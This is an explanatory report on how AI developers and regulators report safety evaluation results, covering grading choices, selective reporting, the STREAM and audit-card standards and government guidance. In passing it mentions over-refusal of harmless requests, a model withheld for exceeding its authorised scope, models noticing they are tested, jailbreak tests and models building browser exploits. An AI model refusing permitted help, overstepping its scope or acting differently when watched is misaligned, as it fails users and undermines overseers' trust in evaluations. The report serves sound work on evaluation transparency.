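# Reporting AI Safety Evaluation Results: Templates, Figures and Automatically Filled Tables

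## How a test result becomes a line in a safety report

A safety evaluation tests how an artificial intelligence (AI) model might cause harm or help a person cause it. Companies that build large language models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run these tests before they release a model. They publish an evaluation report that describes the tests, the results and how the testers interpret them. Outside bodies, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute, also test some models. Their findings are called third-party results, to distinguish them from the developer's own first-party results. Regulators, customers and researchers read the reports to judge whether a release was justified.

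Most evaluations test for either dangerous capability or harmful behaviour. A capability test measures what a model can do when few safeguards restrict it, for example whether it can write a working attack on a web browser. Testers often run it on a "helpful-only" version of the model, from which the developer has removed the safeguards that make it refuse. A behaviour test measures what the model does when somebody asks for something it should decline. Developers tend to report behaviour results as the share of safe answers, so a high score is usually good news, whereas a high score on a capability test is a warning.

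### From model cards to system cards

Safety reports grew out of much shorter documents. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers attach a short document to each trained model, with test results broken down by conditions such as people's age, sex or skin type. Most writers date the proposal to 2019, when it was formally published. It included two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments. The format had nine headings, listed in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), which cover the model's details, its intended use, factors that might affect its performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative results, ethical considerations and caveats. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) gives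 the intended length as a page or two.

*Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) credits competition for the spread of the practice. Programmers choosing between similar models wanted reliable information about performance and limits, and providers who offered it earned trust. Mitchell is describing the success of her own proposal, but the practice is plainly common. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, hosts more than two million, and most carry some documentation.

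The large AI companies now publish longer documents, which they usually call system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, has 319 pages, according to the commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards with their supporting pages and counted about 476,000 words. The system cards in that set averaged about 30,700 words. Evaluation reports take up much of that length, though a system card may also describe training, safeguards and general performance.

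### One score, from question to table

Anthropic's test of harmful requests, in the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, follows the usual steps, starting with a set of items. An item is one question or task, here a request that is harmful or clearly breaks Anthropic's usage policy. The items cover 16 policy areas in seven languages.

A harness, the software that runs the test, sends each item to the model and records the answer. One pass through the items under fixed settings is a run. Settings matter because the same model may answer differently with a system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places before the user's message) or with time to reason before it replies. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that testers use to try to bring out what a model can do.

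A grader, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, then marks each answer according to a rule. Anthropic counts an answer as harmless if it did not facilitate the harm requested. The average of the marks goes into a table. For Fable 5, it is 96.94%, plus or minus 0.21 percentage points. Reports often describe the result in words too. In its summary, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's rate on this kind of test as "slightly lower" than that of Claude Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

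The grading rule can affect the result as much as the model does. In another test in the Fable 5 card, models tried to build a working exploit for the Firefox browser. Each trial scored 0 for no progress, 0.5 for the partial step of controlling the processor's registers, and 1 for a full exploit. Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), and the older Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 8.8%. Anthropic adds that Opus 4.8 frequently reached the partial step, but the published figure counts only full exploits. If Anthropic had averaged the grades instead, Opus 4.8 could have scored up to 54.4%, assuming every incomplete trial earned 0.5. Counting only full exploits is defensible, since a partial exploit does not break into a computer, but that choice affects the size of the gap between the models.

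Mistakes also enter between the test log and the published report. Anthropic corrected its card two weeks after publication because it had described a grading change that the published runs did not yet include. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a similar correction. Nineteen days after release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. To catch such errors, an outsider needs each number's provenance, the record of who produced it and from which run.

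### From the table to the release decision

Developers define thresholds, which are levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards, and then judge whether a model has reached them. No formula turns test results into a release decision. Anthropic's "CB-2" threshold, for instance, is the point at which a model could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Specialists at the company write up their findings, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination.

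In one test of Mythos 5, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist did better than all three teams with a specialist, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic describes this as the strongest evidence on CB-2 from any single evaluation, but judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold because it was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. Anthropic acknowledged that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and put Fable 5 on general release, with filters on advanced biology.

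OpenAI also uses thresholds. When it found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, it added stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups many of the tests by the threshold they inform and puts others under "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which rows were relevant to the decision.

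A poor result may lead a company to change a model before release or to withhold it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted how the two models refuse high-risk requests after their resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) had slipped. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, and released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later.

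### Where selection can enter

Each of these steps requires a choice, and someone who makes it after seeing the scores can pick the option that makes the model look best. Selective reporting means choosing which tests, settings or results to publish after seeing how they came out. It can happen in the choice of tests, model version, wording, run, comparison model or threshold. The cases below show how much room these choices leave for selective reporting. They are not evidence of bad faith, and in most of them the developer disclosed the choice.

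Developers have the most freedom in choosing which tests to publish. Campsie and colleagues found that some cards report dozens of quantitative tests and others only a handful. OpenAI dropped two older tests from the Astra card because recent models scored close to the maximum. That is a sound reason, but readers can no longer compare the card with earlier ones on those tests. With a reporting template, a fixed list of fields that every report must fill in or mark as missing with a reason, readers could at least see that a test had been dropped.

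The items in a test can change while its name stays the same. In the Fable 5 card, the older Claude Mythos Preview has a harmless-response rate of 95.86%. *Section 8*, an outside summary of that model's own card, gives 97.84%. If the summary is accurate, the reported share of unsafe answers nearly doubled, from 2.16% to 4.14%, for a model that had already been released. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to its evaluations, and it had replaced some of the violence prompts with requests for practical help in planning attacks.

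"The model" can also refer to different settings or versions. Fable 5 gave harmless answers to 96.94% of harmful requests through the programming interface with no system prompt, and to 98.51% on the claude.ai website. The unsafe share was therefore 3.06% in the first setting and 1.49% in the second. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives three rates for Claude Opus 4.1: 98.45% with standard thinking, 99.06% with extended thinking and 98.76% overall. Outside testers may not receive the version that the public gets. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worked with an early version that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing a stronger version errs on the side of caution, but testing a weaker one would have made the released model look safer than it was.

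When a test is run several times, the reporter also has to choose how to summarize the results. The UK AI Security Institute let Mythos 5 attack a simulated company network ten times, and the model completed the attack in six. A reporter could truthfully write that the model can take over the network, that it did so in 60% of attempts, or that it does not do so reliably. The Institute reported the full count. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, when an attacker has several attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. An average over the same attempts would look better whenever some attacks succeed and others fail.

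How good a score looks also depends on which scores it is compared with. Mythos 5 scored 88.4% on the Firefox test, ten times the figure for Opus 4.8 but only a quarter above Mythos Preview's 70.8%. Anthropic published both figures. In a subtler case, the Astra card compares models on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacking programs wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Those models scored lower than Astra, which OpenAI says is to be expected. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, so its high score is not due only to practice on the same attacks. The comparison still favours Astra because the prompts were aimed at its predecessors.

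Thresholds leave room for choice when they have no number attached. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 on its biological tests, but he asked what kind of higher score would have changed that conclusion. Preregistration, in which testers file a time-stamped statement of their planned tests, measures and decision rules before they know the results, would require a developer to answer that question in advance. The wording of a verdict can also change. In June 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour by its models as "very low", but by September it had raised the rating to "low". Anthropic attributed the later rating to greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, so the change did not come from a lower test score.

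### An invented refusal test

A small example with invented numbers shows the effect of wording. A developer writes 200 harmful requests and words each one five ways, labeled A to E, without changing what it asks for. Rewording is one kind of perturbation, a small change to an item or its format that should not change the right response. The harness sends each of the 1,000 prompts to the model once, and a grader marks each answer as safe or unsafe.

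Sorted by request, the results look like this:

| Unsafe answers to the request (out of 5) | Number of requests | Unsafe answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| All requests | 200 | 54 |

Sorted by wording, the same 54 unsafe answers look like this:

| Wording | Unsafe answers (out of 200) | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3% |
| B | 8 | 4% |
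| C | 10 | 5% |
| D | 12 | 6% |
| E | 18 | 9% |
| All wordings | 54 (out of 1,000) | 5.4% |

A developer can report that the model gave unsafe answers to 3% of harmful requests by publishing only the result for wording A, or 9% by publishing only the result for wording E. Both figures are correct, and they come from the same model, the same 200 requests and the same grader.

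## What published standards say a report should contain

The developer in that example could publish the 3% without mentioning the other four wordings, and readers could not tell. People who write reporting standards try to prevent this by listing what every report must disclose. They studied existing reports and research, consulted specialists and used expert judgement to decide which details a reader needs. They did not run experiments on which disclosures improve readers' decisions, so a standard's authority depends largely on who wrote it and how widely they consulted.

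### The making of STREAM

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and a model report is roughly what companies call a system card. The criteria began as a checklist that one author had written to analyse earlier reports on weapons-related tests. The three lead authors each expanded it independently, using faults they had seen in recent reports, and then merged their drafts.

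They then asked 23 outside experts for comments. The experts came from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and had experience with transparency standards, chemical and biological test design, or misuse research. Five people used a near-final version to score two recent reports, and the authors clarified the criteria in response.

The experts commented on STREAM, but the authors decided what to keep, so it is best read as the informed view of a small team. The team included staff of METR and SecureBio, which both test models for AI companies, so they knew the practical problems first-hand. They also had some interest in the outcome, because the standard gives outside evaluators a role in vouching for details that a company keeps private.

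STREAM applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and evaluators must meet most of the criteria separately for each benchmark. The information has to appear in the model report itself, so a company earns no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Most criteria have a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a stricter one for the full point. A benchmark normally doesn't have to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones. One that uses an automated grader and a human comparison has to meet 23.

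### The test and its grading

Evaluators must first describe the capability they are testing and the threat it relates to, including the kind of attacker. One example is a small group with no more than undergraduate science training and about $15,000. Without this description, readers cannot judge whether the test suits the danger or which dangers no test covers. For full credit, evaluators must also explain why the test is a suitable measure and where it might differ from the real world.

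Evaluators must then state what result, if any, would rule the capability in or out. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score under 60%, the level of a novice with undergraduate training, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. Evaluators must also disclose whether they chose the score ranges before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues argue that choosing them beforehand promotes impartiality.

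Each test also needs at least one example item with a sample answer, because an example shows difficulty and relevance more directly than a description. An unusually easy or hard example would mislead readers, so evaluators must say whether the example is typical to get full credit. The paper's example ranks at the 54th percentile for difficulty.

The number of items matters because a small test gives a less certain score. Evaluators who used only part of a longer test must say how they picked the items, since a selection of unusually hard ones could make a capable model look weak. They must also describe the answer format and any change to a public test. McCaslin and colleagues mention a benchmark of laboratory protocols that OpenAI converted from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but scores on the new version can't be compared directly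 with older ones.

Several criteria concern grading. Evaluators must say who wrote the answer key or marking rules, what qualifications they had and whether anybody checked their work. If people graded the answers, the report should say how many graders there were, what expertise they had, how they were recruited, whether they knew if an answer came from a person or a model, and how they settled disagreements. It should also include a statistic showing how closely they agreed. Low agreement can mean that the instructions were ambiguous, the items were poor or the experts themselves were unsure of the right answer.

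When a language model does the grading, evaluators are expected to name it, describe any changes they made to it and show an example of its instructions. They are also expected to state whether they compared its marks with those of people or another automated grader, because automated graders have biases, such as favouring models from their own family. In the example given, three microbiologists re-marked 192 of 1,920 answers, and their marks correlated with the automated ones at about 0.8. An evaluator who made no such comparison can still earn full credit by explaining why.

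### The model, its scores and the human comparison

The elicitation criteria begin with the exact model version. If testers used an earlier version than the released one, they should estimate the difference in capability. They must also list the active safeguards and describe any attempts to get around them, because a low score may mean only that the model refused to answer. In that case, an attacker with a jailbreak could still obtain the information. Readers cannot easily guess how safeguards affect scores. In an OpenAI report, for example, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without on two chemical and biological tests.

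Testers then describe their prompts, any tools and any further training they gave the model. For full credit, they must also report the limits on time and text length, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary at random. To justify this level of detail, McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research in which techniques such as tool use and step-by-step reasoning raised a model's scores enough to rival those of much larger models. An outsider can't judge from a phrase like "custom fine-tuning" whether the testers tried hard enough.

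The paper says the mean and the maximum will probably be the most useful results to report in most cases. The mean describes typical behaviour, and the maximum matters because a single dangerous answer could do serious harm. In the paper's example, a model averages 47.3% and reaches 68.8% in its best run. Evaluators must also report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, so that readers can tell whether a gap between two models could be due to chance.

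Evaluators must also report results under alternative test conditions or state that they tried none. In the paper's example, extra scaffolding, which is software that helps a model use tools and work through a task in steps, raises the average from 47.3% to 52.6%. Also loosening resource limits and taking the best of five answers raises it to 63.7%. Routinely reporting such variations makes it harder to publish only the most convenient score. The paper names different levels of safeguards and access to tools as conditions but does not mention rewording, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to report each wording of a refusal test separately.

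Scores also need a comparison, preferably with human experts. "Expert" can mean many things, so the report has to give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. It should also explain how the evaluators drew out the participants' best performance and whether people took the same test as the model, because evaluators often shorten the test for people to save money. In one example, 15 specialists with doctorates average 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Evaluators who have no human baseline must explain why one would be unsuitable and offer another comparison.

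### From scores to a conclusion

The last five criteria concern interpretation, and a developer can meet them once for several tests. The developer should state its overall conclusion about the model's capabilities or risk and link it to the evidence. It should also say what finding would prove the conclusion wrong, and whether it preregistered that condition. Finally, it should predict how models will perform in the near future, which gives governments and others time to prepare and lets readers check the developer's judgement later.

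The report should also state how long the evaluators had to interpret the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams working under intense time pressure from commercial schedules, which raises the risk of errors and misjudgements. Readers can't tell from the scores and verdict alone whether a team had a month or a weekend to study the answers.

Finally, the developer must describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. Specialists may draw different conclusions from the same scores, as they easily could from the crop-disease test of Mythos 5. If a report contains only the final verdict, readers can't tell that specialists disagreed.

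The criteria come with a three-page template. Evaluators can enter some information once for the whole report, including the threat descriptions and the elicitation settings that several tests share. When a company hires an outside evaluator, the authors recommend that the evaluator fill in the parts it knows best, such as how it constructed the test.

### Who tested the model, and on what terms

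STREAM has much less on the relationship between the tester and the company. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting that kind of context. Developers can publish an audit card separately or add it to a system card. The team reviewed 25 papers on AI evaluation and auditing, two of them by its own members, and recorded which kinds of disclosure each recommended. It refined the format after interviewing ten specialists.

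They ask auditors to report six kinds of information:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and track record, which a report can give in aggregate to protect individuals
- what they evaluated, whether they will repeat the test, and what would make the result obsolete, such as substantial further training
- how they carried out the evaluation and why the score is evidence about the question
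- what access and resources they had, including whether they could examine the model's inner workings, whether safeguards were on, and how much time, computing power and money they had
- how the company chose them and who paid them
- who reviewed the work independently, and how readers can ask questions or obtain corrections

Three principles apply throughout. Auditors should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge the limits of their findings.

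By the team's own scoring, 20 of the 25 papers recommend reporting what auditors evaluated and 19 recommend reporting how. Only 12 mention access and resources, and 11 mention how auditors were selected and paid. Readers arguably need these last two items most to judge independence, so the low counts may reflect the field's technical focus more than the items' value.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report for METR, as outside reviewers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they state at the outset that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review was relatively lightweight. Without that statement, readers might assume that METR had inspected the model or Anthropic's records for itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part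 of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering its conclusions.

### Anthropic's recommendations

STREAM covers dangerous capabilities, whereas Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) mainly covers behaviour. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. It bases its recommendations for designing, running and reporting these evaluations on its own experience, so they are narrower expert evidence than STREAM, though Anthropic has run many such tests and has had to correct its own published results.

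In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan lists three steps that Anthropic thinks developers should take first: define what they want to measure before testing, validate AI graders against human judgement, and report uncertainty. Anthropic also wants developers to document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. Validating graders matters because an AI judge may mark an answer that contains harmful information as safe if it also includes a warning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

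Anthropic recommends measuring both harmful help and refusals of harmless requests. A report that gives only the share of harmful requests a model refused doesn't show whether the model recognises harm or just refuses often. A model that refused every question about suicide would score perfectly on a simple refusal test but would fail someone in a crisis. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million grant programme, gives the same advice and tells applicants to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail.

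Anthropic counts a long conversation as failed if the model gives an inappropriate response at any point. The failure rate depends on what is counted. In the invented refusal test, 5.4% of answers were unsafe, but 15% of requests drew at least one unsafe answer, so a report has to state whether it counts answers, requests or whole conversations.

### Where the lists overlap

The table compares STREAM's criteria, the principles and features of audit cards, and Anthropic's recommendations as Ryan summarises them. A dash means the field is absent from that list. "Other guides" means Staufer and colleagues refer readers to specialised guides for technical details of particular kinds of test.

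| Field | STREAM | Audit cards | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the test measures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How testers set it up | Yes, in detail | Yes, in outline | Yes |
| Check on automated graders | Yes | Other guides | Yes |
| Statistical uncertainty | Yes | Other guides | Yes |
| Human comparison | Yes, or a reason for its absence | Other guides | – |
| Example item and answer | Yes | Other guides | – |
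| Result that would rule a capability in or out | Yes | – | – |
| Time for interpretation, and disagreements | Yes | – | – |
| Testers' expertise | Question writers and graders | Yes | – |
| Selection and payment of testers | – | Yes | – |
| Independent review | Mainly for withheld details | Yes | – |
| When the result becomes obsolete | – | Yes | – |
| Refusal of harmless requests | – | – | Yes |

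Only the first two fields, the purpose of the test and its set-up, appear in all three lists. Most of the differences between the lists come from their different aims. A developer reporting a refusal test would do well to combine the lists, because STREAM does not cover excessive refusals and audit cards contain little about statistics.

The two lists are also not independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. McCaslin and colleagues cite audit cards as related work, and both teams drew on much of the same research.

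The Delphi method is a more formal way to find out what specialists agree on. Participants answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), an initiative called Evals-consensus is using this method under a preregistered protocol, with participants from governance, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice. Preregistration leaves the organisers less room to redefine consensus after seeing the answers, but they must still use judgement to choose which practices to put to a vote. The literature review in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which supplies material for a Delphi study of evaluation standards, may under-represent newer or marginal views because it relied on highly cited work. Two reviewers worked on each step of the review to reduce bias.

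### A template for the invented refusal test

The template below combines fields from the three lists and applies them to the 200 harmful requests. The counts come from the earlier example, and the other details are also invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the model give unsafe help when an ordinary user makes a harmful request directly? |
| Decision rule | The model passes if the unsafe rate across all wordings is below 5%. The developer set this limit before the run. |
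| Example | A user asks for a threatening letter to a former partner. The model declines, and the grader marks the answer safe. The item is typical of the set. |
| Items | 200 requests with five wordings each, making 1,000 prompts. The developer used all of them. |
| Authors and checks | The developer's staff wrote the items. Two colleagues from another team confirmed that the wordings of each request ask for the same thing. |
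| Model and safeguards | The release version, with its usual safeguards on. |
| Elicitation | Default settings, one message per prompt, no system prompt, no tools and no jailbreaks. |
| Grading | A language model marked each answer once as safe or unsafe, under a written rule. |
| Check on the grader | Missing. Human graders had not finished marking a sample by the release date. |
| Result | 54 unsafe answers out of 1,000 (5.4%). At least one wording drew an unsafe answer for 30 of the 200 requests (15%). |
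| Result by wording | A 3%, B 4%, C 5%, D 6%, E 9%. |
| Uncertainty | One run. The 95% confidence interval for the overall rate is 3.2% to 7.6%. |
| Human comparison | None, because the test measures the model's behaviour and not its skill. |
| Other comparison | Missing. The developer has not run its previous model on these items. |
| Harmless requests | Missing. The developer has not yet written a matching set. |
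| Testers and review | The developer's own safety team, with full access to the model. Nobody outside the company reviewed the work. |
| Interpretation | The model missed the limit, though the interval includes rates that would pass. Four reviewers had three days. One wanted the rate for wording E to decide. |

The decision rule and the separate results for each wording do the most to reduce selective reporting. The result for wording A or B alone would have met the limit, but a developer that has committed to an average over five wordings has to include all five.

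The template should state whether the confidence interval treats requests or individual answers as the sample. The interval in the table uses the 200 requests, because answers to five wordings of one request tend to be similar and so provide less information than answers to five unrelated requests. Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give a narrower interval, from 4.0% to 6.8%, and make the result look more certain than it is.

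The missing entries are also useful. Without a check on the grader, the 5.4% could be too high or too low by an unknown amount, and without a test on harmless requests, readers can't tell how often the model refuses them. STREAM would need some adaptation for this test, because its criteria about threats and human experts suit tests of capabilities better than tests of refusals. A separate field for wordings would also settle whether they count as alternative test conditions.

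### Work, hazardous detail and box-ticking

Under STREAM, a report on ten tests with automated graders and human comparisons would require up to 185 answers, 18 for each test and five for the overall interpretation, although some could be shared. Evaluators might object that this is too much work. McCaslin and colleagues reply that the standard mostly requires evaluators to describe what they already do. When they wrote example answers, they found that many criteria need only a few sentences, and they hope that a clear template might save time. Their reply is plausible for teams that keep good records, especially since evaluators can earn full credit on some criteria by explaining why a check did not take place. However, the examples were for an imaginary model, and writing those is easier than gathering facts from several teams shortly before a release.

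The objection about hazardous detail is more serious, because a thorough report on a biological test could help an attacker by revealing a dangerous procedure or a way around the model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues removed or changed criteria that their advisers considered sensitive, and they allow redaction. Their example item redacts the pathogen and about 1,000 words of the sample answer, but readers can see that the task calls for a detailed laboratory protocol. Staufer and colleagues also describe redaction as a simple and well-established way to protect confidential information.

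If redaction would leave too little information in the report, STREAM lets the developer give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute. The developer says in its report exactly what it shared, and the independent body adds a statement about it. The developer then loses no credit for withholding the information from the public.

Under this arrangement, readers must trust the outside body rather than the developer, so the access and independence that audit cards record matter more. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says it does not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. STREAM also permits developers to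 withhold proprietary methods. Readers could better judge an omission if the report stated which reason applied, since commercial sensitivity is a much weaker ground for withholding a safety result than the risk of misuse.

Critics may also fear that companies will treat a template as a box-ticking exercise. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by dropping items with no clear value to outside reviewers and replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask about the question writers' experience and whether anybody independently reviewed the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how the evaluators developed a test. The specific questions are harder to answer with a general statement about rigorous testing.

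Asking specific questions about a poor test doesn't make it a good one. A company could get full marks under STREAM by honestly describing a badly flawed evaluation, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. Staufer and colleagues likewise gave full marks for review to a report that said there had been no review and justified its absence. Both teams chose to assess only disclosure, so readers have to notice for themselves that a test was weak or that nobody checked it.

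## What governments and regulators ask for

A developer can ignore STREAM or an audit card without penalty. Governments have more leverage, but most of what they have written about evaluation reports is voluntary guidance for testers. The European Union, California and New York have also placed duties on the largest developers, which differ widely in how much detail they require and who gets to read it.

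### The American draft

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has observed that reports of model performance often lack details readers need to assess validity, and that many reports compare systems without accounting for uncertainty. On 30 January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations of language models that is meant to help address these problems.

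NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the announcement of the draft, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They reflect the centre's experience of testing models with leading American AI companies. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff at AI developers, deployers and outside evaluators, but it also hopes to help people who use the reports, such as procurement specialists. The draft's three parts cover objectives and the choice of benchmarks, running the test, and analysis and reporting.

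The main advice on reporting is to give confidence intervals or standard errors with scores and to claim no more than the benchmark was meant to measure (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). For instance, if a model correctly answers 83 of 100 multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods, a developer can report that score but can't conclude from it that the model could guide a novice through an experiment. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more depth.

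NIST also wants evaluators to begin by writing down what they intend to measure and how they will use the results. They should document whether the benchmark measures the capability directly or is only a proxy for it. Readers can use that record to notice when a developer later claims something the test was not chosen to show. The record is weaker than preregistration because it need not include a pass mark or specify which runs will count. The developer in the invented refusal test could write "we want to know how often the model gives unsafe help" and still pick whichever wording gave the best rate.

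NIST accepted comments until 31 March 2026. No final version seems to have appeared by late November, and the International Network's July guide still links to the initial draft. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports. On 24 November it asked for comments on another draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what they already know.

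NIST said it did not plan to publish the comments it received, so it is hard to tell what most commenters objected to, but some organisations released their own. The *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from a coalition of civil rights groups, commended the framework and suggested ways to strengthen and expand it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) argued that insurers, regulators and certification bodies increasingly rely on evaluation results, and that the advice on qualified claims overlooks readers without technical training. It also asked for guidance on when to repeat an evaluation and for recognition of behavioural safety as a field of its own.

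The point about behavioural safety is fair, because the draft concentrates on capabilities, although NIST notes that many of the practices also apply to properties such as robustness. Other commenters asked for more on reliability, since a model with a high average score can still answer the same question differently between attempts.

### The International Network's guide

Government institutes from several countries have since agreed on a similar text. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science began in November 2024 as a group of AI safety institutes and has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. Its July 2026 guide, *Best Practice*, is for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests.

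The Network based the guide on AI 800-2, so the two texts are not independent endorsements of the same practices. NIST (2026) had already said in February that the Network's preliminary consensus reflected many of the efforts of NIST's own centre, including the draft of AI 800-2.

The guide is most useful on tuning, the adjustments evaluators often make to a test before the final run, such as rewriting an instruction that a model misunderstood. These changes can be legitimate, but an evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports only the best has selected the result. The Network therefore asks evaluators to record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results. They should also record the settings they discarded.

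Evaluators should tune on different items from those they use for the reported score. The Network calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests dividing the items into three sets:

- two to five items for looking at the model's behaviour by hand
- 70–80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% of the items for the final result, which evaluators should not look at while tuning

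Splitting the items this way makes the final score less certain. If the developer in the refusal example tuned its test and kept only 50 of the 200 requests for the final run, the confidence interval would be about twice as wide. All five wordings of a request would also have to go into the same set, or the developer would be tuning on near-copies of the final items. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of items in each set matters more.

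Several other recommendations concern choices that can change a published score. Evaluators should report how much reasoning effort they allowed the model, how they combined several attempts at one item, and which company served the model, because different providers can run the same model with materially different capabilities. If the model says during a test that it is probably being tested, evaluators should report that alongside the score and discuss how it might affect validity.

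The glossary describes preregistration as best practice and defines it as documenting, reviewing and approving both the experiments and draft reports of the results before starting to set up the model for testing. However, the Network does not include preregistration among its steps for evaluators or ask them to lodge the plan where outsiders could check it.

The guide also has a narrow scope. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow every step and still not know whether a score of 60% is alarming. It excludes tests of safeguards, giving automated refusal tests as an example, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The invented refusal test is excluded for both reasons, though the guide's advice on tuning and records would suit it well.

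### Canada on what to share and what to withhold

The Canadian AI Safety Institute addresses interpretation in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, its contribution to a series of posts by members of the Network. It appears on the website of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department responsible for the institute. The post applies to developers, government agencies and independent researchers, and to all kinds of evaluation.

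At a minimum, evaluators should state why they ran the test and which uses of the model it concerns, how they measured the result, which model and settings they tested, how far readers can rely on the findings, and any conflict of interest, including their relationship with the developer. Audit cards cover that relationship in more detail.

ISED is unusually clear that the language and writing style of the prompts can determine the result, and it asks evaluators to describe both. It also distinguishes a test in which a user asks once from one in which people ask the same thing in hundreds of ways to obtain a forbidden answer. Under this advice, a developer that tested only wording A would have to make clear that its 3% applied to a single phrasing, and readers worried about determined attackers would know to look for other evidence.

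ISED says almost every evaluation should have a confidence interval. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for its accuracy on similar questions. A second model that scores 87 may be no better, because the two intervals overlap, although overlap is only a rough guide. If both models answered the same 100 questions, the evaluator can compare them more precisely question by question.

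ISED favours transparency by default but accepts three reasons to withhold detail. The first two are that people could misuse hazardous test items or details of how to get round safeguards, and STREAM also allows for these risks. The third is contamination, since a published test may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being more capable.

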